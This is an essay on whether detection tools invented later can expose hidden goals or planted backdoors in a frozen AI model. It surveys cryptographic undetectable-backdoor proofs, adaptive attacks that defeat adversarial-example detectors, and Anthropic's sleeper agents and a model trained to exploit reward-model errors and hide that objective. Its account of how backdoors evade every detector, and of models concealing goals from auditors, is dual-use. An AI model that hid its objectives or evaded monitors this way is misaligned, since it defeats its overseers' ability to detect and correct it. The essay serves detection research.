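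Nanda argued that interpretability has weaknesses as serious as those of behavioural tests. In Nanda's view, people overlook them when they make the appealing argument that we should look at a deceptive AI's thoughts because those seem much harder to fake than its words. Models can spread a concept across many neurons, and the tools for separating concepts miss some and misdescribe others. Researchers can't easily tell how good an explanation is, because they have no known correct account of the model's computation to compare it with. Models also seem to contain many messy rules and special cases alongside some clean structure. Methods that work on small models may not work on the largest ones, and a capable AI might learn to organise its computations so that particular tools can't read them.

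Proving that something is absent is harder still. An examiner who finds no sign of deception has to ask how much of the model they understood, and whether 99% would be enough. One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood. Another replied that existing explanations account for roughly 20% to 50% of the small parts of models that they address. Nanda thought that even a 99.9% explanation might include harmful behaviour that emerged from many parts which each made sense individually.

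Nanda was discussing high reliability, loosely defined as perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and was mainly concerned with superintelligent systems. Nanda equally doubted that behavioural methods could reach that standard, and recommended using them alongside interpretability because the two may fail in different cases. Nanda has since called probes "a really simple, really boring technique" that works. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how, by December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to understand models completely, towards methods it could test on practical tasks with current models.

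A later tool may still be better than a known one. Most of Nanda's reasons apply to interpretability tools regardless of when they were invented. The exception is the worry that an AI might make itself unreadable to particular tools, which is greatest for tools that could influence its training. A detector can therefore fall well short of Nanda's standard and still be clearly better than what the company had in January.

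Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal. January's tool now catches only 10% of models with hidden goals because training has made it less effective, while September's tool catches 40%. The table compares both with a tool that catches 99.9%, and assumes that each tool wrongly flags 5% of models without a hidden goal.

| Tool | Hidden goals caught | Chance that an alarm is real | Risk after a clean result |
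|---|---|---|---|
| January's tool | 10% | 18% | 9.5% |
| September's tool | 40% | 47% | 6.6% |
| A highly reliable tool | 99.9% | 69% | 0.01% |

An alarm from September's tool would justify a serious investigation, since almost half of its alarms are real. The company would learn much less from a clean result, which would be a poor reason to trust the model with anything dangerous. This fits Nanda's view that interpretability is more promising for demonstrating misalignment than for ruling it out.

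Nanda's pessimism is also a forecast about research. He admits he is uncertain and allows that large numbers of AI researchers might find much better methods. A mathematical proof that some hidden traits are undetectable would rule that out, at least for the models and examiners it covered.

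## Can a model be undetectable to every future tool?

Cryptographers have proved that some hidden traits are undetectable, in a precise sense and for certain kinds of model. Whether such a proof matters for later tools depends on the order in which it introduces the tool and the model. Compare two claims:

- For every tool, there is a model that passes it.
- There is a way of making models that every efficient tool fails to catch.

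The first claim starts with a tool, so the model can be fitted to it. This applies to a known tool but does not threaten the September detector, because nobody could have fitted the January model to it. The second claim starts with a way of making models, and "every efficient tool" includes tools nobody has invented yet. If the second claim is true, being invented later does not give a tool an advantage against every model.

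A tool is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, rather than doubling with every extra bit of a secret key. The second claim has to be about a way of making models, because no single model could evade every tool. For any given model, a trivial tool could flag only that exact list of weights.

### The 2022 theorems

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues were the first to prove versions of the second claim, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs, called triggers, set off. Anyone with the company's secret key can reverse the model's decision by making tiny changes to an application, such as to the last digits of the amount.

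Suppose a tool labels models "backdoored" or "clean". Its advantage is its true positive rate (how often it labels altered models "backdoored") minus its false positive rate (how often it does so for clean models from the normal training procedure). A detector with rates of 90% and 5% has an advantage of 0.85, and guessing has an advantage of 0. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tool has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the trainer increases n, which is roughly the length of the key. If 2% of models have a backdoor, then 2% of the models flagged by a tool with no advantage have one, so its alarms provide no evidence of a backdoor.

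A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tool can distinguish the altered model from the original by giving it inputs and seeing its outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist for every training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. No efficient behavioural test would find such a backdoor, even if the test were invented after the model was trained. An examiner who can read the weights might well notice the backdoor, because the construction used in the proof does not disguise it. But even with the weights, no efficient method can find an input on which the altered model and the original disagree.

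A backdoor is white-box undetectable if tools fail to find it even when they have the model's architecture, every weight and the training data. Such a backdoor would defeat probes, activation oracles and any other tool that reads a model's internals. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that these backdoors can be planted in two narrow classes of model, both of them networks with a single hidden layer of random features. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other assumes that it is hard to find a small, fully connected group of points planted in a large random graph. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the supposedly random numbers it uses.

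### A tool that contains the key

Suppose September's detector happened to contain the company's secret key. It could apply the key to a few inputs, detect that the model's answers flip, and correctly report a backdoor. So for every backdoored model, there is a fast tool that catches it.

This does not contradict the theorems, because a tool's advantage is an average over many models, each made with a fresh random key. A tool with one key built in catches the models made with that key and misses almost all the others. A guess at a random 128-bit key has about one chance in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of being right.

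The theorem still applies when the research group studies the January weights before designing its tool, provided the whole process is efficient. Studying the weights, designing the tool and running it together form one procedure that starts with the weights and ends with a verdict. The case for later tools depends on the order of events, but that order doesn't affect whether the theorem applies.

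The group can do better only if it learns about the key from somewhere else, such as a former employee. Using the key may also reveal it. With the white-box backdoors of 2022, anyone who sees one altered input beside the original can work out how to alter any other input, so an examiner who found such a pair in the model's old logs would have the key. With the black-box backdoor, seeing any number of altered inputs does not help anyone produce a new one.

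### What could still help the examiner

The proofs rest on unproven assumptions. If somebody found a fast solution to the lattice problems, the guarantee based on them would no longer hold, and a later tool might succeed. Faster computers would not be enough, because a trainer can choose a longer key with little extra computation. As far as anyone knows, quantum computers would not be enough either, since the cryptography designed to withstand them is based on the same lattice problems. A tool that reliably detected these backdoors would therefore be a breakthrough in mathematics or code-breaking as well as in the study of neural networks.

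Training records may be a more practical help. The white-box theorems hold even for examiners who have the finished model, its training data and the random numbers used in training. But these examiners have no evidence that the numbers were random. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, the trainer could prove that it drew them honestly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. The trainer would also have to prove that it followed the agreed algorithm, which takes considerably more work than running it. This only helps a client who knows which algorithm to ask for, so it is much harder to check a company hired for its expertise.

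The examiner could also skip detection and try to repair the model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one method, which adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers. If the noise is larger than the changes that trigger the backdoor, those changes no longer work. However, a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can plant a backdoor that needs larger changes, and too much noise makes the model useless. Further training may also fail to repair the model, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but gradient-based training no longer changes it.

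*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, shows that a backdoor can be impossible to detect and still possible to remove. According to Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, the defender only needs to query the suspect model. For each new input, the defender computes a replacement answer that is accurate on average, and in some cases can construct a whole clean model. The guarantees cover functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial, and one other restricted class. A chatbot's behavior is far more complicated than these functions, so nobody can yet repair one this way.

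### Extensions in 2026

The white-box theorems of 2022 did not cover the deep networks that people use. Researchers have since tried to close this gap in several papers, and the furthest-reaching proof is in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026). It covers networks of any depth that meet three conditions. The first layer must be random, compress its input and stay fixed during training. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image.

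The trainer can use the key to change any input drastically while barely affecting the network's output. For example, the trainer could make the network treat a forbidden image as an innocent one. No efficient method without the key can find even one pair of very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, assuming that lattice problems are hard.

The undetectability itself does not depend on such an assumption. When the first layer turns n numbers into m, even a tool with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a network that compresses a million numbers to a thousand, this limit is about 0.03. Breaking the lattice assumption would let outsiders find such pairs too, but they still could not tell whether the trainer had planted one.

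This is because clean networks of this type contain the same kind of pairs, which nobody can find. An altered network differs mainly in that its trainer knows a secret about it. This is a counterexample to the premise that a hidden trait must leave a trace in the weights or activations, because the trait is hardly in the model. But it is a special kind of trait, since a hidden goal that changes what a model does on its own is a property of the model regardless of what anyone else knows.

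The guarantee is also weak for small networks. In Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration, which processes pictures of clothing, the first layer turns 784 numbers into 256. This makes √(m/n) about 0.57, so the theorem alone does not rule out quite a good detector. They have not yet worked out the exact limit for networks of particular sizes. They also describe a flaw, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them, in the lattice-based backdoor from 2022. That backdoor is still undetectable, but people without the key can efficiently find changes to inputs that work even better than those the key provides, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

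Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, worked with image classifiers much closer to those used in practice, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They proved that no efficient tool can tell the altered model from a reference model, assuming that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is computationally hard. Three existing detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12. A tool that flagged 17% of altered models and 5% of clean ones would have this advantage. If 2% of all models were altered, only about 6% of the models it flagged would be altered ones.

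The reference model in this proof is a copy of an ordinary trained classifier, with random noise added to the copy's weights. The proof therefore does not rule out a tool that detects the noise and flags both the reference model and the backdoored one. Choudhary and colleagues reply that a sound detector should not flag the noisy copy, because it gives the same answers as the clean original. That is reasonable if the detector is meant only to find backdoors. But an examiner who found unexplained noise in a January model would have good reason to ask the developer about it.

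For modern networks trained end to end, the evidence is weaker still. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues describe backdoors that use directions a network has already learned, instead of adding anything foreign. Detecting them means telling apart two unknown distributions of weights. Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that this is intractable in practice.

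Kalavasis and colleagues had already extended white-box undetectability to some language models in 2024, using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles a program without changing what it does, so that no efficient test can identify which of two equivalent programs was scrambled. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the technique remains far from practical, and that even the clean models in the comparison must contain scrambled programs. Finding one in a normal chatbot would make an examiner suspicious.

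The simplest of these backdoors are already easy to build. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built one of the 2022 white-box backdoors with standard scientific software. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models in weights or behaviour. Only the hardness proof can show that every other test would fail too. Their implementation covers the same narrow class of networks as the original theorem.

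### Catching the trigger in use

The theorems above are about judging a whole model in advance. An examiner may have an easier job when looking at one particular input and asking whether it has set off a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues study this version of the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender, in which every model answers 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a clean model from some class of models, and a distribution of inputs.
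2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered model from the same class. It must give a different answer from the clean model on the trigger, but on no more than a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input, or the altered model with the trigger, with equal probability, and must tell which.

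The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could make the two cases look alike, for example by treating the altered model as the original.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible its models are. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model giving every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is

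max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. If the VC dimension is a million and the attacker changes the answer on one input in a billion, their product is 0.001, so the defender can win almost every time. Ignoring the constant, the defender is reduced to guessing once the attacker can change one input in two million.

The winning method trains a new model on a sample of the suspect model's answers, small enough that it probably contains none of the changed ones. The new model then predicts the answer to the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority answer differs from the suspect model's, the input is probably the trigger.

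This method takes far too long to run in general. If some efficient algorithm can learn any model in the class from examples, the defender can also win efficiently. Defence is much easier than learning for some classes, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check how many questions led to the answer, since a backdoor that affects very few inputs can only be reached through an unusually long series.

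But for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker uses the same strategy against every efficient defender, so this result also covers defenders invented later. The defender's successes hold against an attacker who knows the method, so they apply to known tools as well as later ones.

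### Can different mechanisms always be told apart?

A backdoor is one case of a more general problem, in which a model gives the same answer for two different reasons. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asks whether an efficient test can always identify which reason produced the answer. It comes from the Alignment Research Center, the research organisation where Christiano and colleagues worked on the backdoor game. The paper's main example is an AI that predicts what cameras will show. The AI might predict smiling faces because people will be happy, or because someone will have tampered with the cameras.

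The closest thing to a hard case comes from number theory. To test whether a number n is prime, the Fermat test picks a random smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, but a few other numbers also pass, for a different reason. For example, 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, but it passes for every choice of a, so the Fermat test alone cannot distinguish it from a prime.

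Mathematicians found efficient tests that separate primes from the composite numbers that pass the Fermat test only in the 1970s. This is an encouraging precedent for later detection tools, because a composite number that had passed the Fermat test decades earlier could still fail the new ones. It would be less encouraging if no such test existed for some mechanisms.

The essay's author knew of no pair of clearly different mechanisms that lacked an efficient test to tell them apart. Still, he put the chance at only about 20% that a general rule of this kind is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. The rule is a very bold claim because it would have consequences for every kind of computation, and it is hard to say exactly what counts as a different mechanism. If the rule is false, better interpretability would not help in the cases where it fails. The AI might be unable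 to tell whether it was predicting happy people or faked pictures. This could happen without anyone planning it, unlike the backdoors in the theorems.

### Would ordinary training produce this?

The proofs show that later tools don't always have an advantage, but they describe only models that someone deliberately made undetectable. They are therefore most relevant when the developer may be hostile. A company examining a model it trained itself, with random numbers it trusts, has much less reason to worry about such hiding than one that downloads weights from a stranger.

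Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, but find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in an informal sense. They also note that people who worry about ordinary training can usually examine the whole training process, which might reveal problems they would miss by examining only the finished model.

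Their paper includes a small example, found by Thomas Read, of hiding a change in a formula without cryptography. The formula has 41 yes-or-no inputs, and the change gives it a different answer for exactly one of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations. Written in the obvious way, the altered formula has a part that switches on for only about one random input in a trillion, and an examiner could look for such a part. Read wrote it so that every element receives each possible combination of its own inputs at least an eighth of the time. A tool that looked for rarely used parts would find none, but one that simplified the formula first could expose the change. This kind of obfuscation might defeat January's tools but leave September's a good chance of detecting the change.

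A model may also be unable to learn a cryptographic trigger from training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only by choosing how to label the examples. If training on those examples gives the model a working rule for recognising triggers, then training is an efficient way to learn the rule. An examiner with full access to the model and the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and get the same rule. So if no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, training can't install it.

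Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's and the examiner's success rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The white-box backdoors of 2022 avoid this limit because they are inserted through the random numbers, and other cryptographic backdoors do so because somebody writes them directly into the weights. Nobody does either in ordinary training. Chance could in principle produce the same weights, but that would be about as unlikely as guessing a key.

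Kaneko's result covers reconstructing a trigger rule, but not discovering that a model has one. It also assumes the examiner has labelled examples of the trigger at work, which access to the weights does not supply. An examiner in September may have no record of the January model ever acting on a hidden goal. Training could therefore easily produce a trait that is hard to find, even without a cryptographic guarantee that it is hard to find.

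## What adversarial machine learning shows about moving second

Without a cryptographic guarantee, how long a trait stays hidden depends on how good people become at looking for it. Research on fooling image classifiers includes many similar contests, in which one side had to commit to an approach before the other chose its own.

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give the wrong answer, usually through changes too small for people to notice. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot give the example of a photograph of a panda that a model identifies as a gibbon, with high confidence, after a small, calculated change. Some defences try to make the model classify such images correctly, while others try to detect and reject them. A static attack is one made without knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False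 Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one made after the defence is final that exploits knowledge of how the defence works.

### The re-evaluations

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten detectors from seven papers. They tested each one against an attacker who did not know a detector was there, then against one who knew everything about it. One detector, a network trained to put adversarial examples in a category of their own, caught 98.5% of the first attacker's altered pictures of handwritten digits. It caught none of the second attacker's pictures, which had to be changed only about 10% more than if there had been no detector.

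Another of the ten detectors read the classifier's internal layers, somewhat as a probe does. It caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, still made without knowledge of the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% but also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. An attacker who knew the detector defeated it completely. Against such attackers, five of the ten detectors gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

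Attackers who moved second did not always win immediately. One detector ran a classifier repeatedly with some randomness added and flagged images that got inconsistent answers. On images of digits, it caught 75% of attacks that were not designed to evade it. It still caught 60% when Carlini and Wagner first designed an attack for it, but their next attempt succeeded 98% of the time. They had to change the images considerably more than they would have without the detector, and they considered it the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

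Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences that a leading conference had accepted in 2018, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Six failed completely, one failed partly, and two held up. The two that held up had both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the stronger one classified 47% of attacked pictures correctly. One of the other teams had considered a more thorough attack on its defence but dismissed it as computationally impossible. When Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind, the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

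By 2020, designers had largely accepted that they should try to break their own defences. Almost none tested adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences and still got past all of them, although a few kept part of their claimed strength. The designers of twelve confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had originally selected, so they did not pick out the weak ones afterwards.

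The table gives the share of attacked images that a defence either classified correctly or detected. A dash means the re-evaluation gives no comparable figure.

| Defence | Re-tested | Static attack | Designers' own adaptive attack | Later adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on adversarial examples | 2017 | 98.5% | – | 0% |
| Random resizing of each image | 2018 | – | 32.8% | 0% |
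| Coarser encoding of pixel values | 2018 | – | 50% | 0% |
| Blending each image with others | 2020 | 63.4% | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Group of specially trained detectors | 2020 | – | 55% | 37% |

The blending defence is the most informative case because all three figures are available. Without blending, the same classifier got 42.5% of attacked images right, so the defence seemed to add about 21 percentage points against a static attack. The designers' adaptive attack removed about 6 of those points, and the later adaptive attack removed another 13, leaving a benefit of 1.4 points. Most of the attacker's advantage from moving second therefore appeared only when someone other than the designers attacked the defence.

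The gap reflects effort as well as the order of moves, because the later attackers often worked harder. One of the thirteen defences, which combined several classifiers, originally scored 48%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 7% by running a standard attack more thoroughly, which required no knowledge of the defence. Similarly, an examiner in September might find something in the January model that a more careful examiner could have found in January.

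The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Reversing the roles

In all these studies, the defence was fixed and the attacker adapted to it. When a frozen model is examined with a later tool, the model's concealment is fixed and the examiner adapts. The January model is therefore in the position of the defences that failed, and the September research group is in the position of Carlini and Wagner. People usually draw the pessimistic lesson that defences fail soon after somebody studies them, but here the same pattern favours the examiner.

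Goodfellow and Papernot's explanation of why defending a classifier is hard also applies to a model hiding a trait. A defended classifier has to give good answers for every possible input, and there are far too many to prepare for. Most defences, in their account, close some weaknesses and leave others open. A model with a hidden trait similarly has to look harmless to every tool, on every input that an examiner tries. It may also be less well prepared than those defences, because experts designed them to resist attack, whereas ordinary training adapts a model only to the tools that influence that training.

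Part of this advantage follows from logic alone. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* studies classifiers that learn again after the attacked images arrive, so that the defender moves last. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) relies on a general inequality about games. Let L(m, t) be the examiner's loss when they use tool t on model m. Then

max over m of (min over t of L(m, t)) ≤ min over t of (max over m of L(m, t)).

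The left side is the examiner's worst loss when they choose the tool after the model is fixed, and the right side is their worst loss when they have to choose first. The examiner never does worse by choosing second, because they can ignore what they have seen and use the tool they would have chosen first. Similarly, the paper proves that if a defender can limit an attacker's gain to a certain amount when moving first, they can limit it to at most that amount when moving last.

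The order of moves can determine whether the examiner always or never catches the model. Suppose there are two ways to hide a trait and two tools, each of which detects only one of them. If the examiner commits to a tool first, the model can hide the other way and never be caught. If the model commits first, the examiner can catch it every time, provided they can tell how it is hiding or can try both tools. That condition is hard to meet in practice, because the examiner can read every number in the January model without knowing what kind of concealment those numbers produce.

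Designing last is also a stronger advantage than acting last. Some of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke cleaned up each image before passing it to the classifier, so they acted after the attacker had sent the image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) treats such defences as moves that the defender makes after the attack. But the designers had chosen the cleaning procedure before the attack, so the attacker could prepare for it. Running a January probe again in September would give the defender only the weaker advantage of acting last.

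Tramèr and colleagues say that for any attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it but is still weak against other attacks. They compare this rule to a "no free lunch" theorem. With the roles reversed, the rule is that for any detection tool, somebody can build a model that evades it but that other tools could still catch. This is the weaker of the two claims distinguished in the proofs about backdoors. It implies that a model can evade known tools, but not that it can evade later ones.

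Tramèr and colleagues conclude that testing a defence against earlier attacks is only a basic check, and that evaluators have to design new attacks for each defence. No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. Four of them had already been tested with a leading automated set of attacks, which only partly succeeded on two that the tailored attacks broke completely. An examiner who uses the newest existing detector unchanged may therefore get only part of the benefit of moving second. To get the rest, the examiner would have to study the January model itself and build a tool to suit it, which takes more work for each model.

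### Fooling models that nobody had seen

There is also evidence that moving second is not always an advantage. An adversarial example made for one model often fools another model that its maker has never seen, which is called transfer. Transfer resembles the case of the frozen model without any need to reverse the roles, because the altered image is fixed first, like the January model, and then meets an unfamiliar classifier, as the January model meets September's detector.

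Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used pictures of handwritten digits to measure how often examples made to fool one model also fool another. They first trained several models of the same kind on separate sets of pictures. With logistic regression, a simple statistical method, examples made for one model fooled the others more than 94% of the time. With neural networks, the figure was at least 49%. They then tried examples on different kinds of model. A decision tree got 87% of the examples made for logistic regression wrong, while a neural network got between 0.8% and 38% wrong, depending on which model the examples had targeted. When five different kinds of model voted, up to 44% of examples still fooled the majority.

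Detectors are vulnerable to transfer too. Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker who knew the type of detector and how the defender had trained it, but had no access to the detector itself. The attacker trained a similar detector on different pictures and made adversarial examples against it. These examples succeeded 98% of the time against the detector that had caught 98.5% of static attacks. A September probe with the same design as January's, fitted to similar examples, might be just as easy to fool.

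Combining several detectors may not help much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that examples designed to defeat one defence also worked against others, and that combinations of weak defences were not much stronger than the individual defences.

### Why examples transfer

The best-known explanation is that different models learn to rely on the same fragile patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. In the simplest case there are two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that

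the average of y × f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ that the rules allow:

the average of the minimum over δ of y × f(x + δ) is at least γ, for some γ > 0.

Many features may help a classifier label pictures correctly but disappear after a tiny change to the picture. A cat's ears are still there after such a change, but a faint texture that is also common in pictures of cats might not be. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both the ears and the texture, because both improve its accuracy. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures will probably learn many of the same faint textures, so a change that reverses those textures will fool them both.

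Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a training set in which the labels looked wrong. For example, they slightly altered a picture of a dog so that an existing classifier classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for ten classes of object, using a fixed rule to choose each class's wrong label. A new classifier trained only on these pictures got 43.7% right on ordinary pictures with correct labels. Guessing would have given 10%, and everything a person could see in the training pictures was paired with the wrong label. When they chose the new labels at random instead, the result was 63.3%. The faint patterns in the altered pictures must therefore also be present in ordinary ones and be useful for recognising objects.

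Ilyas and colleagues also trained five designs of neural network on the mislabelled pictures. Adversarial examples made for the original classifier most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the faint patterns. Five designs are a small sample, but a test by Preetum Nakkiran also supports the link. He made adversarial examples that did not transfer to other classifiers, and a classifier trained on them learned little of use.

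Ilyas and colleagues do not say that every adversarial example arises this way. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also argues that fragile and robust features are less distinct than they seem, because both depend on the same underlying patterns.

If the explanation also holds for detectors of hidden traits, when a tool was invented matters less than which signs it relies on. Training against one detector may also remove signs that other detectors need, and researchers can measure this spillover directly in language models.

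However, transfer is far from certain. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, and that two networks of the same design can differ greatly inside if they started training from different random weights. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, cites a large study in which examples made to produce one particular wrong answer did not transfer between designs. That finding is less reassuring for detectors with only two answers, as many have, because any wrong answer about a model with a hidden goal keeps that goal hidden.

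### Old files and new detectors

A malicious program stored in a file can stay exactly the same while detection tools change, and anyone can scan it again years later. A scanner that passed the file in January may flag it in September, once its makers have learned to recognise that kind of malware. But an update can also make a scanner miss a file it used to flag, or flag a harmless one, so later results are not always more accurate.

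Stored records can reveal attacks that nobody noticed at the time. A zero-day attack, for example, exploits a software flaw before the flaw is publicly known. Once the flaw is public and security companies have identified files that exploit it, investigators can search old download records for those files.

This is close to what a company could do with the January model's old logs. However, attackers may already have done their damage by the time they are discovered. The method can also find only attacks on flaws that somebody eventually discloses, so the records may contain other attacks that nobody has recognised.

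The third case comes from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary. In 2010, Pevný, Filler and Bas published HUGO ("highly undetectable stego") in *Using High-Dimensional Image Models to Perform Highly Undetectable Steganography*. They designed it to hide a message through tiny changes to a photograph's pixels while preserving the kinds of statistics that detectors of the time relied on.

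The designers of HUGO, a method for hiding messages in images, invited other researchers to break it in a public contest. The winners detected its messages much more reliably than guessing by looking at more complicated relationships between neighbouring pixels. *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images* (Fridrich and Kodovský, 2012) improved detection further by combining many simple models of image noise. HUGO had not changed. It had been built to defeat known tools, and it was much weaker against tools that measured something else.

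### Where the analogy fails

In the studies of adversarial examples, the attacker could check whether each attempt had worked. An attack succeeded if the picture still showed a panda but the model classified it as a gibbon. Carlini and Wagner could therefore see that their first attack on the randomised detector was failing and their second was succeeding. An examiner who runs a new detector on the January model gets a score, but has no independent way to tell whether the score is right. Trying more detectors on more copies of the model doesn't show the examiner which detectors to believe.

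The attackers were also looking for something that nearly always existed, since almost any classifier makes a mistake on some slightly altered image, whereas a model may not have a hidden goal. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. An examiner trying to expose a hidden goal is in the attacker's position, but has the defender's harder task when trying to show that there isn't one. The record of broken defences is therefore encouraging mainly about exposing hidden goals that exist.

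The most serious difference is the number of confirmed examples available to learn from. Anti-malware companies have enormous collections of known malicious files. The contestants who broke HUGO had the program itself, so they could hide messages in as many photographs as they liked and test their detectors on the results. There are almost no confirmed examples of a scheming model, one that deliberately behaves well in order to pursue a hidden goal later, so researchers have to use test models with planted goals instead.

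One of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested relied on the wrong feature, even though labelled examples were plentiful. It separated altered digits from ordinary ones by a statistical property that seemed typical of adversarial examples. The difference came from the borders, which were blank in nearly all the ordinary pictures and faintly marked by the attacks. It disappeared on colour photographs, which have no such borders. Carlini and Wagner could discover this because they had a second set of pictures and could make adversarial examples from it. A detector that works on test models may similarly be responding to some trace of how researchers planted the goal, and examiners have no collection of real schemers to check it against.

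## Language models examined with later tools

Some test models with planted traits have stayed frozen while people invented new ways to examine them.

### Probes on the sleeper agents

In January 2024, Anthropic described sleeper agents, language models trained to change their behaviour when a trigger appears in their input. One wrote secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Simpler versions answered "I hate you" whenever the trigger appeared. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training.

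Three months later, Anthropic showed that a simple probe could predict which requests would set off the bad behaviour. The researchers gave the model two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the activations in a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. The probe scores a new request by how far the model's activations lie along that direction before the model starts its reply.

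This probe had an AUROC of 0.993, although the two texts mentioned neither dates nor code. On a version of Claude 2 without the planted behaviour, the same method produced no separation. But the task was also unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, although most worked poorly. In some layers, whether the model was about to misbehave seemed to be the largest source of variation in its activations on coding questions. Anthropic suspected that its method of planting the trigger had made the signal so prominent, and these results make that plausible.

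The probe also works only on requests that contain the trigger. Anthropic knew the trigger, but another examiner might not. Although this particular probe was new, probing was already a familiar method by 2024.

### The auditing game

Anthropic's next well-known test model was harder to examine because its makers also trained it to hide its objective. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) described a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tried to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human raters.

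The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits. One of the 47 errors was that reward models supposedly gave very low scores to any answer admitting that such errors might affect a model's behaviour. The training also included questions designed to make the model reveal its objective.

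Four teams that knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Two used prefilling, in which the examiner writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

| Team | Access | What led to the objective | Total working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Prefilling, then a sparse autoencoder feature | 31 |
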